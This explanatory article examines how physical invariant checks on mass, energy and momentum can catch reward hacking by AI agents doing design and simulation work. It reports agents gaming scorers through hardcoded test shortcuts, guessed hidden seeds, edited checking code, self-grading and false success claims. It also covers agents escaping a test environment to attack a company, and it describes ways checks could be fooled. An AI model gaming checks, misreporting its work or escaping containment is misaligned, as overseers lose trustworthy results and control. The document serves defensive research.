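# Using physical invariants to catch reward hacking in scientific and engineering agents

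## Reward hacking, physical invariants and the errors a check can make

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a simulator. Engineers and scientists now give agents whole technical tasks, like designing an aircraft or writing a program that forecasts storm surges. A computer usually scores the outcome, since reading everything the agent did would take too long. Some agents reach a high score without doing the work that the score should measure, which is called reward hacking or gaming. One proposed defence is to test the submitted result against physical rules that a correct simulation obeys whatever the design, such as that mass does not vanish inside a pipe. A program can run these tests without knowing the right answer.

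### One task from brief to score

A hypothetical but ordinary task is to design a duct that carries air to an engine with as little pressure loss as possible. *CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a system that works through jobs of this type, such as the flow through a nozzle. The system uses OpenFOAM, an open-source program for computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the simulation of moving gases and liquids.

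A language model first turns the written request into a case: the shape, the state of the incoming air, and the boundary conditions, which fix what happens at the inlet, outlet and walls. Code then divides the space inside the duct into a mesh of small cells. The solver computes the pressure and velocity in every cell, updating the values step by step. Other routines reduce these values to a few measurements. The language model reads the measurements, proposes a correction if something looks wrong, and writes a report. For the duct, the reported result is a single number, such as a pressure loss of 2.1%, which a scoring program converts into points.

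ALL-clear exit from a simulation is weak evidence that its result is right. As Oza and colleagues point out, a solver can stop normally and produce plausible pictures while the boundary conditions are wrong, the mesh is too coarse or the flow has not settled. They encountered the last problem in a study of turbulent flow past a cube, where the solver completed and the average drag steadied, but the swings in the sideways force were still growing.

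The verifier is the program or model that decides whether a submitted result counts, and much depends on how much access the agent has to it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) sets agents 26 long engineering tasks, one of which is to design an electric aircraft. The agent gets a brief, a working first design, a parts catalogue and up to eight hours, but it cannot run the private simulator that grades the design. After submission, the simulator simulates the aircraft's flight under 34 held-out conditions, which are test cases or operating conditions that the agent cannot see or query while it works.

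### Gaming and honest mistakes

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as the discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and divides it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the score itself is flawed. If the duct's score counts pressure loss but doesn't require a minimum airflow, an agent can get full marks within the rules by setting the air speed close to zero. In the second, the score is reasonable but the environment allows too much. For example, the agent may be able to overwrite the file from which the scoring program reads the pressure loss. Fixing the first kind means improving the score, while fixing the second means repairing a bug or adding a restriction.

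To give reviewers a definition they could apply to a log, Cole and colleagues counted an exploit attempt when an agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering work. They found exploit attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). Submissions fell short without an exploit attempt far more often. Across the tasks that allowed the comparison, submissions scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases the agents could test against, a gap too large for exploits in 1.3% of trials to explain.

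Honest error is also common in simulation. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three language models write input files for MOOSE, a framework for simulating several physical processes at once. Of the files that ran, 41–60% conflicted with an expert's reference version, so they solved a different problem. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, the figure was 68%. The three models wrote each file in a single attempt and saw no score, so gaming is an unlikely explanation. These figures and the 1.3% come from different tasks, so their ratio means little. Still, they suggest that when a physics check raises an alarm, the cause is more often honest error than reward hacking.

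A perfect score alone does not show whether an agent made honest mistakes or gamed the check. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) used a small office task, matching six orders to delivery records, and wrote three scripts that each got a perfect visible score with only half the work correct. The first tried all six orders and made honest mistakes on three. The second matched three orders and marked all six complete. The third matched three and deleted the others from the list. Kezendirane could tell the honest script from the gamed ones only by replaying the log and undoing the suspect action. The visible score then fell to one half for the two gamed scripts and stayed perfect for the honest one. This procedure labels behaviour and cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

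A physics check has less evidence to work with because it inspects only the submitted result. If air disappears halfway down the duct, the cause may be a mistyped boundary condition or a doctored output file, and the missing mass is the same in both cases. Evidence of intent must come from elsewhere. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) relies on reasoning traces in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them, and on repetition, since a model that repeatedly uses the same hack is unlikely to be doing so by accident.

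Even the full transcript sometimes does not show whether a model was reward hacking. METR, which evaluates AI models, left one task out of its tally in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The task allowed only a small set of operations, and many runs used forbidden ones, but METR could not tell whether the models had learned to break the rule for a better score or had forgotten it.

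How much the model's intent matters depends on the purpose of the check. NIST, the US standards institute, holds that a measurement's validity depends on whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, whatever the model's own intent was. An engineer deciding whether to build the duct can also disregard the model's intent, since a wrong pressure loss is useless however it arose. A developer who wants to know whether a model cheats needs the log as well as the check.

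### What an invariant check computes

An invariant is a property that every correct result must have under stated assumptions. For steady flow through a duct with solid walls, the mass of air entering each second equals the mass leaving. Suppose the agent's result has 2.00 kg entering each second and 1.94 kg leaving. The residual, which is the amount by which a result fails to satisfy an equation or balance, is 0.06 kg per second, or 3% of the inflow.

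The tolerance τ is the largest residual r that the check accepts, so a result passes when r ≤ τ. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the check would reject this duct. With a tolerance of zero, it would reject nearly everything, because computers round numbers and a mesh only approximates a continuous flow. NASA's handbook on models and simulations (2026) describes such numerical errors as inherent in the machines and the methods.

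(Solvers print residuals too. Those measure how nearly the solver has satisfied the equations in its input, so they can be tiny when the input itself is wrong.)

Designers turn residuals into scores in different ways. *WorldSolver* (2026), a test of agents that write physics simulators, rescales each raw residual and combines it over the whole run, typically for three to five rules per case, and hides the laws it uses from the agent. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) treats the tolerance τ as uncertain instead of using a sharp cut-off, so a result with residual r earns the probability that τ is at least r. The score falls gradually as the violation grows, so a model in training can earn more by reducing a violation even if it doesn't eliminate it.

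The checks fall into four families:

- Conservation checks compare what enters, leaves and builds up inside a system.
- Dimensional checks test whether the two sides of a formula carry the same kind of unit, so that nobody adds a length to a time.
- Limit checks compare a result with a bound that no real device can beat, such as the maximum efficiency of a heat engine.
- Symmetry checks change the input in a known way, for example by mirroring the duct, and test whether the output changes to match.

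Symmetry checks often rest on a metamorphic relation, a known relation between the outputs of two runs whose inputs differ in a known way.

These checks appeal to verifier designers because none needs a known correct answer. Most automatic scoring compares a submission with a reference solution, but a new design has none. Nobody would simulate a new duct if they already knew its pressure loss. The mass balance needs only the result and the assumptions. The same law can also be used to check many problems. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) draws on a library of 147 templates for physical laws, which a checker fills with the quantities of each problem. The model earns reward for reasoning that obeys these laws, whether or not its final answer is right. This helps training on problems where the model never reaches the right answer, but it also rewards consistent reasoning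 that ends in a wrong one.

A check can also serve as an acceptance gate, a fixed rule that a result must pass regardless of what the agent says about it. In CFD Forge, the language model may propose accepting a result, but acceptance depends only on the fixed checks.

### What a violation shows and what a pass shows

In any invariant check, a correct result satisfies the invariant if the assumptions hold, so a violation means that the result or an assumption is wrong. Passing the check does not prove that the result is correct or that the assumptions hold.

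A check can reject a correct result when its assumptions don't hold. The NPARC Alliance's *Verification Assessment*, a guide on a NASA website to checking flow simulations, notes that total pressure (roughly the pressure the air would have if it came to rest without losses) should stay constant or fall along an engine inlet. A reported rise in a plain duct therefore means that something is wrong, but a fan in the duct is meant to raise total pressure. A check that inflow equals outflow can also reject a correct result, because air can build up inside the duct when the flow changes over time. For such runs, Oza and colleagues add the change in stored mass to the balance.

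A duct full of still air shows how a reward hack can pass physical checks. No air enters or leaves, so the mass residual is zero. The units are right, the mirrored duct gives the mirrored answer, and total pressure does not rise. The result passes a check from each of the four families, and its zero pressure loss is the best possible score on the badly written brief. A rule requiring a minimum airflow would catch it, but someone has to think of that rule, and *WorldSolver* acknowledges that no finite set of metrics can capture every relevant physical rule.

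*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways of checking an AI system's claims in eight tiers. The top tier is proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs line by line, so a claim they accept must be true. Simulators, physical instruments and conservation laws share the third tier. Passing a third-tier check doesn't prove a claim, because a faulty mechanism can still produce the right number, but the survey rates these checks as hard for an agent to fool without solving the problem. That rating seems fair for a private simulator with hidden test conditions, but it is too generous for a conservation law on its own, as the still air example shows.

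### Verification and validation

Simulation engineers had to decide when to trust a computed number long before AI agents did, and they split the question in two. Verification, or "solving the equations right", means checking, for the duct, whether the program solved its airflow equations accurately. Validation, which the NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment* describes as "solving the right equations", means checking whether those equations, with their simplified treatment of turbulence, match what happens in a real duct. Validation needs what NASA calls a referent, meaning data, knowledge or theory to compare the simulation with, and it covers only what the referent covers. The NPARC Alliance warns that nobody can validate a whole flow code, only its use for a range of applications with experimental data.

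Invariant checks are mostly a part of verification, and engineers have never treated them as sufficient for it. The NPARC Alliance lists consistency checks, such as the mass balance, as the third of six verification steps. The first two steps are a review of the code and a test that the solver has settled. The last three are tests with finer meshes, tests with shorter time steps, and a comparison with highly accurate solutions.

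Song and colleagues found input files that encoded the wrong equations. By the formal definition this is a verification problem, because the implementation does not match the intended description, though the slogans would suggest a validation problem. A mass balance could easily miss the error, since the wrong problem may also conserve mass. Song and colleagues instead read the equations off the input file and compare them with the intended ones. This works without a known answer but requires a precise statement of the problem.

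The word "verifier" adds to the confusion. In AI training, it means whatever decides that a result counts, which may involve very little of what an engineer would call verification.

### False alarms and misses

A check that accepts or flags results can go wrong in two ways.

| | Check accepts | Check flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Result is correct** | Right decision | False alarm |
| **Result is wrong, through gaming or honest error** | Miss | Right decision, but no evidence of intent |

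To measure both rates, researchers need results they already know to be right or wrong. A common method is to plant faults, which means inserting errors on purpose to see whether a check finds them. Song and colleagues made 962 harmless rewrites of correct input files, and their check accepted all of them, so it raised no false alarms. They also made 1,313 changes that altered the physics, of which the check flagged 1,286 and accepted none of the other 27. These are strong results for planted faults, but an agent trying to pass the check will not choose its errors the way a researcher does.

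How much a pass should raise confidence in a result depends on the check's miss rate, the share of wrong results it accepts. Suppose that half of all submitted results are wrong, roughly what Song and colleagues saw, and that a check accepts every correct result along with 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 results, it accepts 50 correct and 40 wrong, so a pass raises the chance that a result is correct from 50% to only 56%. If the check accepted just 5% of the wrong results, a pass would raise that chance to 95%. The miss rate depends on which wrong results agents submit as well as on the check itself.

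Tightening a tolerance usually reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Kezendirane found the same tradeoff when a small language model checked the logs of the office task for gaming. With one prompt, the model caught 13 of 14 exploit attempts but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another, it flagged none of the honest failures but caught only 4 of the exploit attempts. Kezendirane counts the flagged honest failures as false alarms because the model was meant to find gaming. A correctness check would be right to flag them, since the work was wrong.

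The phrase "false positive" has two opposite meanings in this literature. In work on detecting cheating, a positive is a flag. METR writes that its detection methods have a very high false-positive rate, meaning that they flag many runs in which the agent did not cheat. In papers on training with verifiers, a positive is an acceptance, so a false positive is wrong work that the verifier accepts. *Gaia2* (2026) uses the phrase this way for an agent that learned to fill its answers with complicated code until the language model judging them accepted wrong work.

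In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) also use "false negative" for a correct answer that the verifier rejects, listed in the table as a false alarm. They call every accepted wrong answer a "hack", whatever produced it. A hack rate defined this way includes honest mistakes, so it doesn't measure how often a model tries to cheat.

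## How agents game design and simulation tasks

An agent designing the duct could earn an undeserved score in four ways, depending on what it exploits.

| What the agent exploits | Example for the duct |
|---|---|
| Errors in the simulator | A shape on which the solver creates pressure from nothing |
| The choice of model, mesh, inputs or parameters | Walls without friction |
| The scoring machinery | An edited score file |
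| The report | A pressure loss that no simulation produced |

### Errors in the simulator

Simulators approximate physics, and a program that searches for high scores can find conditions where the approximation fails. Stories of this mostly spread by word of mouth until researchers began to collect them. *AI Finds A Way* gathers 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, continuing a collection that Lehman and colleagues published in 2020.

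In one classic story, an evolutionary algorithm bred simulated creatures for speed. The simulator advanced time in coarse steps, so part of a creature's body could sink into the floor before the program detected contact. The program then pushed the body out, with more force the deeper it had sunk. Creatures that exploited this got more energy from the floor than they put in.

To see how the trick works, suppose a 1 kg body moves down at 1 m/s and each time step lasts 0.01 seconds. The body can be 1 cm inside the floor when the program first detects the overlap. If the floor pushes back with 300 newtons at that depth, one step adds 3 m/s upwards, so the body leaves at 2 m/s and its kinetic energy rises from 0.5 to 2 joules. With steps a tenth as long, the push starts earlier and more gently, and the body leaves at close to 1 m/s.

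An energy check would reveal 1.5 joules with no source. The check requires a record of the whole motion, including the work done by the creature's muscles, because strong muscles could also produce a high final speed.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a better-known case in 2020. They trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine, with boxes, ramps and walls that the players could move. *AI Finds A Way* describes several exploits that the players found. Physics checks would have caught some of these exploits but not others.

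In an early version, the playground had no edge, so the hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards behind it forever, which breaks no law of physics. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving the area.

Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the engine let players apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. In reality, a rider who pushes forward against a box pushes the box backward, and their combined momentum changes only through an outside force, such as friction with the ground. A check on the combined momentum would flag the surfing, unless it followed the engine in counting the force players apply to themselves as an outside force.

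The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the wall and out of play. The ramp keeps its mass, so a mass balance would not detect this exploit, but a check that solid bodies do not overlap would.

Simulators that are neural networks have more errors for agents to exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. The player learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting and put out fireballs as they formed, which the real game doesn't allow. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that training a player this way leads it to situations unlike the imitation's training data, where the imitation is wrong.

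An agent could also exploit a network that predicts airflow by proposing duct shapes for which the predictions are too favorable. Such a network may not conserve mass unless its designers build in that constraint, so a mass balance on the predicted flow has a fair chance of exposing the error.

An agent can behave strangely in a simulator without exploiting its errors. Batra and colleagues (2024) removed a rule that ended each run when a humanoid robot fell over, and the robot learned to glide along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. Judging by their account, this obeys the simulated physics, so a physics check should accept it, though whether it counts as walking depends on the task description.

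### The choice of model, mesh, inputs and parameters

Even a simulator without errors gives a wrong answer if the agent sets up the wrong problem. In a straight duct of constant width, where the air's density hardly changes, the force from the pressure drop balances the friction on the walls. If the duct's cross-section is 0.02 square metres and the pressure drops by 2,100 pascals, about 2.1% of atmospheric pressure, both forces are 42 newtons. If the agent then changes one setting so that air slides along the walls without friction, both forces become zero and the momentum balance closes as well as before.

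A rule that real walls always cause some loss would catch this crude version, but not an agent that modelled rough walls as smooth, because that would lower the loss by a believable amount.

The choice of mesh gives an agent similar freedom. A solver like OpenFOAM calculates the flow between two neighbouring cells once, then subtracts it from one cell and adds it to the other, so mass balances on coarse and fine meshes alike. An agent could simulate the same duct on ten meshes and submit the run with the lowest loss, and every balance would still close. Repeating the run on a finer mesh would expose this.

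*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares reward hacking by research agents to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the favourable ones. The result may depend on an unstated assumption, with no obvious error in the report. Deliberate cases are also hard to document, because an engineer has good reasons to try several meshes, and the commands look the same whether the agent is checking its result or looking for a favourable one.

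In an OWE-Bench task about detecting worn bearings from vibrations, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol tuned its method on a simulator it had written. Cole and colleagues found that this simulator was far easier than the unseen machines in the hidden test. The choice looks like a mistake, because it lowered Sol's score. The same choice would have raised the score of an agent graded on its own simulator.

### The scoring machinery

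Checks based on physical invariants don't detect tampering with a score file. If an agent changes a pressure loss from 2.1% to 0.4% in the file that the scoring program reads, the underlying simulation is still correct and passes every balance check. The scoring program could catch the change by recalculating the loss from the raw pressures, but this only compares two numbers and needs no physical law.

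An agent can also exploit the way a score is measured, even in real hardware. Bird and Layzell (2002) had an evolutionary algorithm connect transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. They left out capacitors, which normally set the wave's frequency. One circuit earned a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed an unsteady signal. The algorithm had built a radio receiver that amplified waves from nearby computers. These waves were stable enough to score well over the 2 milliseconds measured.

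No real circuit can violate conservation of energy, so an energy balance that included the incoming radio waves would close even if the circuit was receiving a signal rather than generating one. A symmetry check would have been better at detecting this, because a true oscillator keeps its frequency in a shielded room, while a receiver loses its signal.

AI agents now go to much greater lengths to reach a scorer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped an offline test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents could do the same in a design task with a badly isolated scorer, and a mass balance would not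 reveal it.

### The report

An agent can misrepresent what it did without tampering with the simulation or the scorer. In an early example, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot claw by asking people which of two video clips looked closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers added visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

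A claw that holds an object in the air must support the object's weight, and the simulator can report the contact forces. Checking those forces could have helped here, but the people judging the clips saw only an image from a single angle.

Language models can give false accounts of what they did. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked. Asking the agent how it got its pressure loss figure is therefore a weak check.

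Tasks where the agent produces the evidence itself seem especially prone to gaming. Huang and colleagues gave 17 language models 38 research tasks, without telling them to cheat. The models gamed 30.5% of runs on open-ended tasks, such as planning an experiment, running it and writing up the findings, compared with 2.9% on tasks that required a specific working program. In one open-ended task, every model that took part built its own evaluation and graded itself.

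A physics check is better at catching false reports when the agent must submit more of its data. If the agent reports only a loss of 0.4%, there is almost nothing to check. If it must also submit the pressure and velocity in every cell, it has to keep them consistent to hide a false result. Suppose the agent simulating the straight duct edits the pressures so that the drop is 400 pascals but leaves the velocities alone. The pressure force is now 8 newtons, but the velocities near the walls still imply 42 newtons of friction, so the momentum residual is 34 newtons. To pass the check, the agent would have to forge a whole flow that obeys the equations, and it would be easier to simulate a duct with frictionless walls instead.

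### What the OWE-Bench audit found

Cole and colleagues tested 14 models on the 26 tasks of OWE-Bench, running each model eight times on each task for a total of 2,912 trials. Eight tasks are in software engineering, seven in scientific computing, six in machine learning and five in physical engineering. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting design or program, and 100% is an estimate of what current technology could achieve. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6%.

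The aircraft task shows how the benchmark limits gaming. The agent can measure parts on a budget, write its own physics models and fly twelve practice flights. The score depends on 34 hidden flights, which span three missions and vary in wind, build quality and mechanism behaviour. Only one of 112 attempts reached the 100% mark. Twelve flights give the agent little chance to search for errors in the simulator, whereas the hide-and-seek players could practise until they found one.

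In another task, the agent writes a procedure for sizing the concrete frames of ten unseen buildings. A cheaper frame earns points only after it passes structural checks.

Ten of the 38 exploit attempts, the largest group, came from a computer-aided design (CAD) task in which the agent must write a program that converts unfamiliar drawings into 3D parts. The programs instead looked up the name of the part family and returned geometry copied from public worked examples. Six of the ten trials earned some reward, but three of those six scored no better than the task's baseline. Cole and colleagues consider these ten attempts the least clear-cut. Without them, the rate of exploit attempts falls from 1.3% to 1.0%.

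In seven other trials, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was supposed to speed up MicroPython, a small version of the Python language. It wrote special shortcuts for functions in the public test programs, and all seven submissions failed the hidden checks. Beam 1.0 renamed unchanged starter code in four trials to get past a rule against submitting it. Inkling tried to hide some of its changes by editing the program that collects them, and later undid the edit. Sol tried to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing the random seeds that generated them. GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7, in one trial each, kept data outside the permitted memory in a task on code for graphics processors.

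Physical engineering therefore accounts for at least ten of the 38 attempts (26%), a rate of at least 1.8% across its 560 trials. Cole and colleagues report no attempts in scientific computing, but they do not name the task for every attempt, so some could have occurred there.

Cole and colleagues relied on the commands an agent ran, such as a sweep through private seeds, to distinguish gaming attempts from mistakes. An agent's written reasoning could support a finding but was never required, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. They also counted attempts that failed or that the agent undid. They recorded false claims of success and ambiguous cases separately, and left out eleven borderline trials. In one type of borderline trial, the agent ran its own measurements through an edited copy of a checking program.

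Language models read all 2,912 trials, and people then checked each counted finding by hand. The 1.3% is best read as a lower bound, because the hand check removes false positives but cannot recover attempts the models missed. A strict rule about purpose also lowers the count by excluding any exploit that resembles ordinary engineering, such as a convenient choice of mesh.

No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader runs separately from the agent and uses its own clean copy of the checking code. The benchmark's builders had also told agents to seek high scores without doing the work, sometimes with access to the grader's source code, and had reviewed each task for exploits before accepting it. Eight attempts to game the tasks still earned a reward. Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero, which changed no model's rank.

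### The gap between provided and hidden cases

The 18-point gap between provided and hidden cases is an average over 21 tasks, and it varies widely among them. In physical engineering the average is 13 points, with 13 for the aircraft and only 3 for the concrete buildings. In scientific computing it is 22 points, but that average covers only three tasks. Filling cloud gaps in satellite images of new regions has a gap of 70 points, and the other two tasks have gaps that are close to zero or slightly negative. Without the two tasks that deliberately test transfer to new machines or regions, the overall gap is 12 points.

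Some of the gap comes from overfitting to the examples. Argon, in its best attempt at another CAD task, rebuilt two example parts perfectly but scored only 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on hidden parts of the same kinds. Harder hidden cases also widen the gap. For the concrete buildings, Cole and colleagues compared the agents' designs with the best known ones and traced about half of the agents' extra gap to building size, which matters more in the hidden set.

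The agents did not anticipate this. When shown the logs of their finished runs, they expected a gap of 5.5 points. In one experiment, agents got another hour to improve a finished design or program. Those told to validate each change on the provided cases scored no better than those without that instruction (a difference of −0.1 points).

An invariant check on the same provided cases would have a similar limitation, because an aircraft that flies well in calm air and badly in gusts obeys Newton's laws in both. The check tests only whether a simulated flight is physically consistent, so the hidden flights are needed to judge the design.

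### Cheating rates on other tasks

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security startup Gray Swan, lists current cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The estimates are imprecise. For example, the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

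We can learn little about physics from these figures. The scenarios, which Gray Swan calls "ordinary tasks", take place in 11 environments. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking because the agent crossed a boundary. This definition is broader than scoring without doing the work.

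How often agents cheat also depends on opportunity and instructions. Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs, but the OWE-Bench audit attributes at most three attempts in 208 trials to it. The two tests use different tasks and define cheating differently, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. A team of agents on a design task could therefore cheat much more often than the same agents working alone.

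### Which exploits physics checks can reach

Physics checks are naturally suited to catching agents that exploit simulator errors. These exploits often create energy or momentum from nothing, or move one solid through another. A check can detect such violations if it has a record of the whole run and does not rely on the simulator's mistaken assumptions.

Checks on physical invariants mostly cannot catch an agent that games a task through its choice of model, mesh or inputs, because the result is a consistent solution to a different problem. They can catch it when the result violates a known physical bound, and repeating the run on finer meshes can help catch some of the other cases. Invariant checks can catch false reports only if the agent has to submit the data behind its claims. They cannot detect tampering with the scoring system, so the scorer should be kept where the agent cannot modify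 it.

A physics check would not have caught any of the attempts that Cole and colleagues describe. The copied CAD parts were valid shapes, and the renamed code and guessed seeds involved no physics. An isolated grader and hidden cases stopped most of the attempts from succeeding. However, OWE-Bench also gave agents little opportunity to exploit a simulator. Cole and colleagues point out that some other engineering benchmarks let agents query the grader's own simulation while they work, which gives them far more chances to find the simulator's errors.

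## Conservation checks on mass, energy and momentum

Every conservation check starts from a control volume, a fixed region with a boundary, such as the inside of the duct. The mass in the region can change in only two ways: air crosses the boundary, or something inside the region adds or removes air. If M is the stored mass, ṁ is a flow in kilograms per second and S is the rate at which sources add mass, then

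dM/dt + ṁ_out − ṁ_in − S = 0

A plain duct has no sources, so S is zero. In steady flow M is also constant, so inflow equals outflow. Energy and momentum obey the same equation, with different quantities in its terms.

| Quantity | What the duct stores | What crosses the boundary | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | The air inside | Air | None |
| Momentum | Mass times velocity of the air inside | Momentum that the air carries | Forces from pressure, walls and gravity |
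| Energy | Heat and motion of the air inside | Energy that the air carries, plus the work of pressure at the openings | Heaters and fans, minus heat lost through the walls |

Suppose 2 kg of air enters each second at 50 m/s and leaves at 80 m/s. The air carries out 60 newtons more momentum per second than it brings in, so in steady flow the forces on it must add up to 60 newtons. Momentum has a direction, so a three-dimensional simulation has three such balances.

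A momentum balance could have exposed an exploit from 1997. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier. The search produced braking forces so large that the force value overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or pilot, so the software received a perfect score. A 10-tonne aircraft landing at 60 m/s has to lose 600,000 newton-seconds of momentum to stop, which takes an average force of 200,000 newtons over three seconds. If the simulator records zero force while the aircraft stops, the momentum balance is off by the full 600,000 newton-seconds.

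### From a result to a residual

A program can carry out the check in five steps:

1. Extract the flow through each face of the boundary, and the density in each cell before and after a time step.
2. Add up the flows to get ṁ_in and ṁ_out, and the densities times cell volumes to get M.
3. Subtract, giving the residual r = (M_new − M_old)/Δt + ṁ_out − ṁ_in − S.
4. Normalise, by dividing the size of r by a natural scale such as the inflow.
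5. Compare the result with the tolerance.

Suppose 2.000 kg/s enters the duct, 1.950 kg/s leaves, and the stored mass increases at 0.048 kg/s. The residual is 0.048 + 1.950 − 2.000 = −0.002 kg/s, or 0.1% of the inflow. Without the storage term, it would be −0.050 kg/s, or 2.5%. A check with a 0.5% tolerance therefore accepts the result only if it includes the storage term.

The storage term can be much larger than this. Oza and colleagues simulated air at twice the speed of sound hitting a step in a channel. At the end of the run, 16% less air was leaving than entering, because mass was building up behind a moving shock front. When they included storage, the residual never exceeded 6 × 10⁻¹¹ of the flow, far below their limit of 10⁻⁶.

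A residual that small is rounding error, since the solver conserves mass by construction. Oza and colleagues explain that the check detects accounting errors, such as a missing boundary flow, a spurious source or a faulty restart, but not errors from a coarse mesh.

Leaving the storage term out of the balance helps check whether a flow has become steady, because any difference between inflow and outflow then shows that it has not. Oza and colleagues stopped one nozzle simulation after 1 millisecond. The conditions at the exit agreed with theory to within 0.7%, but inflow and outflow differed by 1.35%, against a limit of 0.1%. After 6 milliseconds, the difference was about 0.06%. If they had only compared the exit conditions with theory, they would have accepted the run too early.

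The choice of scale in the fourth step also matters. If the region includes a tank holding 1,000 kg of air, an unexplained loss of 0.05 kg/s is 2.5% of the 2 kg/s inflow but only 0.005% of the stored mass per second. If the check divides by stored mass, an agent that can choose the region could hide a leak by enlarging the region. Dividing by the inflow fails for a duct full of still air, because the program would divide zero by zero.

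Small residuals can add up. A loss of 0.002 kg/s passes a 0.5% tolerance at every step, but over an hour 7.2 kg of air disappears. A checker can catch this by also summing the signed residuals over the whole run, because rounding errors mostly cancel in that sum while a steady leak accumulates.

The checker can have bugs too. An early version of the check by Oza and colleagues compared masses stored before and after a simulation restart, so it reported a failed balance in a healthy run that only needed more time. They no longer subtract values across a restart.

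### Global and cell-by-cell balances

A global balance treats the whole duct as one control volume, while a cell-by-cell balance applies the equation to every cell of the mesh. The global balance is easier to compute but can miss errors that cancel across cells.

Suppose a steady-flow result for a duct has a mass flow rate of 2.00 kg/s at the inlet, 1.80 kg/s halfway along and 2.00 kg/s at the outlet. The global residual is zero, but checking each half separately shows that the first loses 0.20 kg/s and the second gains 0.20 kg/s with no source. An agent that overwrote the middle of the flow field, perhaps to hide backward flow, could leave this pattern.

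Errors in individual cells can cancel in the global residual because each internal face belongs to two cells. The flow through a face is outflow for one cell and inflow for the other, so adding the residuals of all the cells cancels these flows and leaves the global residual. A checker should therefore report either the largest cell residual by magnitude or the sum of the cell residuals' absolute values. The location of a large residual also helps an engineer find the fault.

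The cell-by-cell check needs the solver's own values for the flow through each cell face, but many result files contain only the velocity at the centre of each cell. Estimating the face flows from those velocities adds interpolation error, so a genuine result no longer balances to within rounding error and the tolerance has to be looser.

### How a simulator creates energy

Energy is harder to conserve than mass, because a standard way of stepping a moving body through time adds energy by itself.

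The simplest example is a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a frictionless spring. Let x be its position, v its velocity and ω its frequency in radians per second. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x, and the energy per kilogram is E = ½v² + ½ω²x². Explicit Euler, the simplest integrator (the rule that advances a simulation from one moment to the next), uses the old position and velocity for both updates:

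x_new = x + vΔt

v_new = v − ω²xΔt

Substituting the new values into the energy gives

E_new = ½(v − ω²xΔt)² + ½ω²(x + vΔt)²

When the squares are multiplied out, the terms −ω²xvΔt and +ω²xvΔt cancel, leaving

E_new = (1 + (ωΔt)²) E

So the energy grows at every step, wherever the weight is in its swing. With ωΔt = 0.1, or about 63 steps per swing, it grows by 1% per step and reaches 2.7 times its initial value after 100 steps. With a time step a tenth as long, covering the same simulated time takes 1,000 steps, and the energy grows by only about 10%.

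An optimiser can exploit this effect without having a model of it. If the score rewards speed, designs with extra energy score higher, and the search keeps them. By the formula, a higher frequency or a longer time step adds more energy. In the example, doubling the frequency makes the energy grow 50-fold in 100 steps instead of 2.7-fold.

Evolutionary searches have exploited simulator errors that create energy. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts that Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in a simulator that used Euler's method. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and used the energy added by integration errors to swim fast. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps long enough for them to gain energy by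 sinking into the floor.

An agent that writes its own simulation can choose the integrator and the time step. Many textbooks teach explicit Euler first, so an agent's use of it is weak evidence of gaming.

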